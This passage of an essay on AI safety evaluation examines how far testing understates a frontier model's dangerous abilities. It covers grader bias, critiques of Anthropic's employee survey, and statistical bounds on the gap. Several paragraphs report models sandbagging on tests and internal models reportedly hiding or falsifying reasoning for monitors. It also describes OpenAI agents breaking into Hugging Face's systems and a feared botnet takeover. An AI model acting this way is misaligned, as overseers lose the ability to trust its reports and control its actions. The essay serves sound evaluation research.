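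Tests can also share a grader. Mahran cites findings that a benchmark score can change when a different judge marks the same answers, and that an AI judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. If one model grades all ten tests and can't recognise a certain kind of good work, all ten scores will be too low.

For example, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the least worried answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An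 employee who thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

The 16 answers also came from the same questionnaire, whose title and wording may have nudged people towards ruling the ability out. Anthropic asked only the five employees who first gave a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant. Four then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they hadn't used much. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". A larger sample alone wouldn't remove any bias the questionnaire introduced.

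### Whether tests can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can tell how close testers have come to a model's best performance, so they would object to the first step of the calculation and regard any distribution for G as partly invented. They also give reasons why the gap might not behave like a smooth multiplier. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from the material in front of it while it works, and then complete the whole task. Testers can also measure only the dangers they have thought of. A model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify a biological threat that no human has considered, and testers would then have no M to put in the formula.

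No test can guarantee inability, but a failure is stronger evidence of it when the test was more likely to reveal the ability if the model had it. Meta's hacking test gave GPT-4 Turbo no room to reason and no tools, so a failure meant little. A failure means much more if the model was fine-tuned, tested in several scaffolds, and given a large enough budget for its score to level off. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved with the same scaffold as GPT-4 Turbo, so a large elicitation gap in one model doesn't imply one in every model.

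Barnett and Thiergart also object that a dangerous ability could arrive together with the milder "precursor" that developers hope to see first, if the same advance produces both. This objection is more serious for verdicts that rely on a model's distance from dangerous abilities. It is less of a problem with time horizons, since a model that can do 32-hour tasks can normally do 8-hour ones. It is a larger problem for an ability like deceiving a monitor, because nobody has an ordered scale from harmless to dangerous.

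Apollo Research is less pessimistic. In 2024 it introduced the term "evals gap", mainly for the shortage of good tests compared with what company policies and laws already expect tests to establish, and it thought that more money, people and time could close this gap. *Frontier Lag* uses the term more narrowly, for the observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. More tests would supply a value of M where none exists today, and more elicitation research would narrow the distribution of G. Some uncertainty would remain, but the formula allows for it.

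A statistical bound can easily look more precise than it is. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which sketches a safety case about AI systems that manipulate the people around them, gives the example of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 attempts per task, even if the model never succeeds. The paper notes that realistic manipulation tests need human participants, so running that many would be extremely expensive. Even then, the 99% would account only for sampling error. If a better prompt would make the model succeed half the time, 4,600 failures with the old prompt wouldn't reveal it.

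In the Redwood Research essay, Clymer's conditions for a bound are that the testers outmatch the likely attackers and that the attackers' tools stay fixed. Meeting these conditions would change the distribution of G. If Larch's testers are better than a lone attacker, the attacker will probably get no more out of Larch than the testers did. The median gap might then be 1 and the 90th percentile 3. The chance that Larch is above the 8-hour threshold would fall from 24% to 5%, and the chance that it is above the 32-hour threshold would be below 0.1%. For a state with its own experts and secret tools, the original curve or the longer tail would be more reasonable. The developer therefore needs a separate curve for each kind of attacker, because the verdict can hold for some kinds and not others.

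Clymer doesn't treat the conditions as easy to meet, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Some abilities might come from what a model learns over a month on the job, and short training runs may be unable to bring them out. Clymer also lists three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging:

- It can't work out how to sandbag.
- Its scores continue the trend from earlier models.
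- It fails at hard tasks and succeeds at easy ones, without odd exceptions.

The first no longer offers much reassurance. Clymer thought that models at the time were only just approaching the reasoning ability that sandbagging requires. Mills has since reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that, according to insiders, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. The other two are still useful for hacking and programming, where testers know roughly what scores to expect.

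For a model acting on its own, neither Clymer nor Barnett and Thiergart offer a distribution that a developer could simply adopt.

### Whether current models are still far enough away

Someone can accept all of this and still think the elicitation gap hardly matters, because current models are too far from catastrophic ability for any realistic gap to cover the distance. If T/M were 1,000, the chance that a model is above the threshold would be only about 0.03%, even using the curve with the longer tail.

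Several published verdicts have relied partly on the model's abilities falling short of a dangerous level. In October 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't expose, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk at that model's level of ability, but that the same rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

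For some threats, Anthropic can no longer argue that its models are too far below a danger threshold for an elicitation gap to matter. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. On that assessment, the model is already past the threshold, and a larger elicitation gap wouldn't change that. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't yet replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon.

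Anthropic still said the model was well below its human researchers at automated AI research, and METR's tests before release were consistent with that. METR later found that the July models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a model can also cross that threshold by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and, in the *System Card*, attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is an example of a developer subtracting confidence because of what it didn't know. But the incidents were mainly evidence about how the models behave, so in the formula they raise q₁ and q₀ more than P(above).

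In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. He argues that a more capable group with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

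METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 6 to 12 months of progress multiplies the horizon by about 3 to 10. If a threshold were 3 times the measured horizon, the curve with the shorter tail would give a 34% chance that the elicitation gap is large enough to reach it. If the threshold were 10 times the measured horizon, the chance would be about 5%. This conversion is rough, because a time horizon doesn't measure the ability to build a botnet, and Amodei was judging agents by what they had done outside a test. But if danger is less than a year away, a gap as large as those researchers have already measured could matter.

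Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some want training of new models to stop. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is weak evidence about any particular threshold, but it is better evidence that the argument from distance has lost support among people who use the newest models. The employees' worry is mostly about control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

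Given these statements, the argument from distance is still reasonably sound for older and weaker models, and for abilities like replacing a whole research staff. Developers no longer rely on it when assessing hacking by the strongest models or help with known biological weapons.

### Observations that should shrink the margin

The distribution of G should change as evidence comes in, and some kinds of evidence should narrow it a lot. If it never changed, critics could fairly object that this approach makes safety impossible to show, because a tester could blame every failure on poor elicitation. The margin would then grow without limit, and no result could support a verdict.

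The most direct evidence that the remaining gap is small is serious further effort that gains little. Suppose Larch's developer fine-tunes it, tries several scaffolds and raises the token budget to 50 million, but the measured horizon rises only from 2 hours to 2.4. The developer might reasonably estimate the remaining gap as a factor of 1.3 at the median and 3 at the 90th percentile. The chance that Larch is above the 8-hour threshold then drops from 24% to about 7%. If the same effort had raised the horizon to 6 hours, the chance would be nearly 50% even with this narrower estimate of the gap, and the developer should withdraw the verdict.

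A long period of public use without reports of an ability is also evidence that the model lacks it, if people were trying to use the ability and others would have heard when they succeeded. METR thought Anthropic's survey was inadequate evidence, but still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field. Suppose that if Larch were above the 8-hour threshold, there would be an 80% chance of a credible report by now. The lack of a report would then lower the chance that Larch is above the threshold from 24% to about 6%. If the chance of a report were only 20%, as it might be when the users are criminals or spies, the lack of one would lower the 24% only to about 20%. METR's inference is much stronger for automated research, which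 companies would advertise, than it would be for covert hacking.

The developer can collect some of this evidence itself when the model runs on its own servers. Riegler and colleagues argue that developers of such models have greater duties because they can observe how users elicit abilities. If thousands of customers try new scaffolds and none gets far beyond the developer's own result, the developer learns something about G that it could not have learned from any test at release. It does not see those attempts when users download the weights and run the model themselves.

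A few intensive attempts can reveal more than a large benchmark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that testers need large samples to estimate average performance, but not to find out what a model can do under good conditions. In a handful of runs, a person can step in when the agent meets a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. If Larch still fails when an expert removes every unrelated obstacle, the developer can rule out many ordinary causes of a gap at once.

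The testers could check the curve by writing down, before each new round of elicitation, how much they expect it to raise the score. If they predicted a 90% range for each of 20 rounds and 18 results fell inside, their assumptions about G would deserve some trust. If only 10 did, the true tail would be longer than they think. They could also use rounds on older models, since the developer can see how far those models' scores later rose. These forecasts test the middle of the distribution better than the extreme tail, so they would help a developer with an 8-hour threshold more than one with a 32-hour threshold.

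More runs in the same scaffold shouldn't shrink the margin much, and neither should a perfect safety record on a test that the model recognises as a test. Some observations should widen it, such as an unexplained drop below the trend of earlier models or a late jump in performance as the token budget rises.

If the margin is still too wide, the developer can limit who uses the model instead of abandoning it or issuing an unsupported verdict. Riegler and colleagues, who are generally critical of relying on restricted access, concede that the elicitation gap is the best argument for it. In the 8-hour case, suppose vetting customers and blocking attacks cut the chance of catastrophe from a model above the threshold from 10% to 2%. The overall danger falls from 2.8% to about 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit, although the developer has learned nothing new about Larch's abilities. The developer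 then has to show that the safeguards are that effective, and they would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download.
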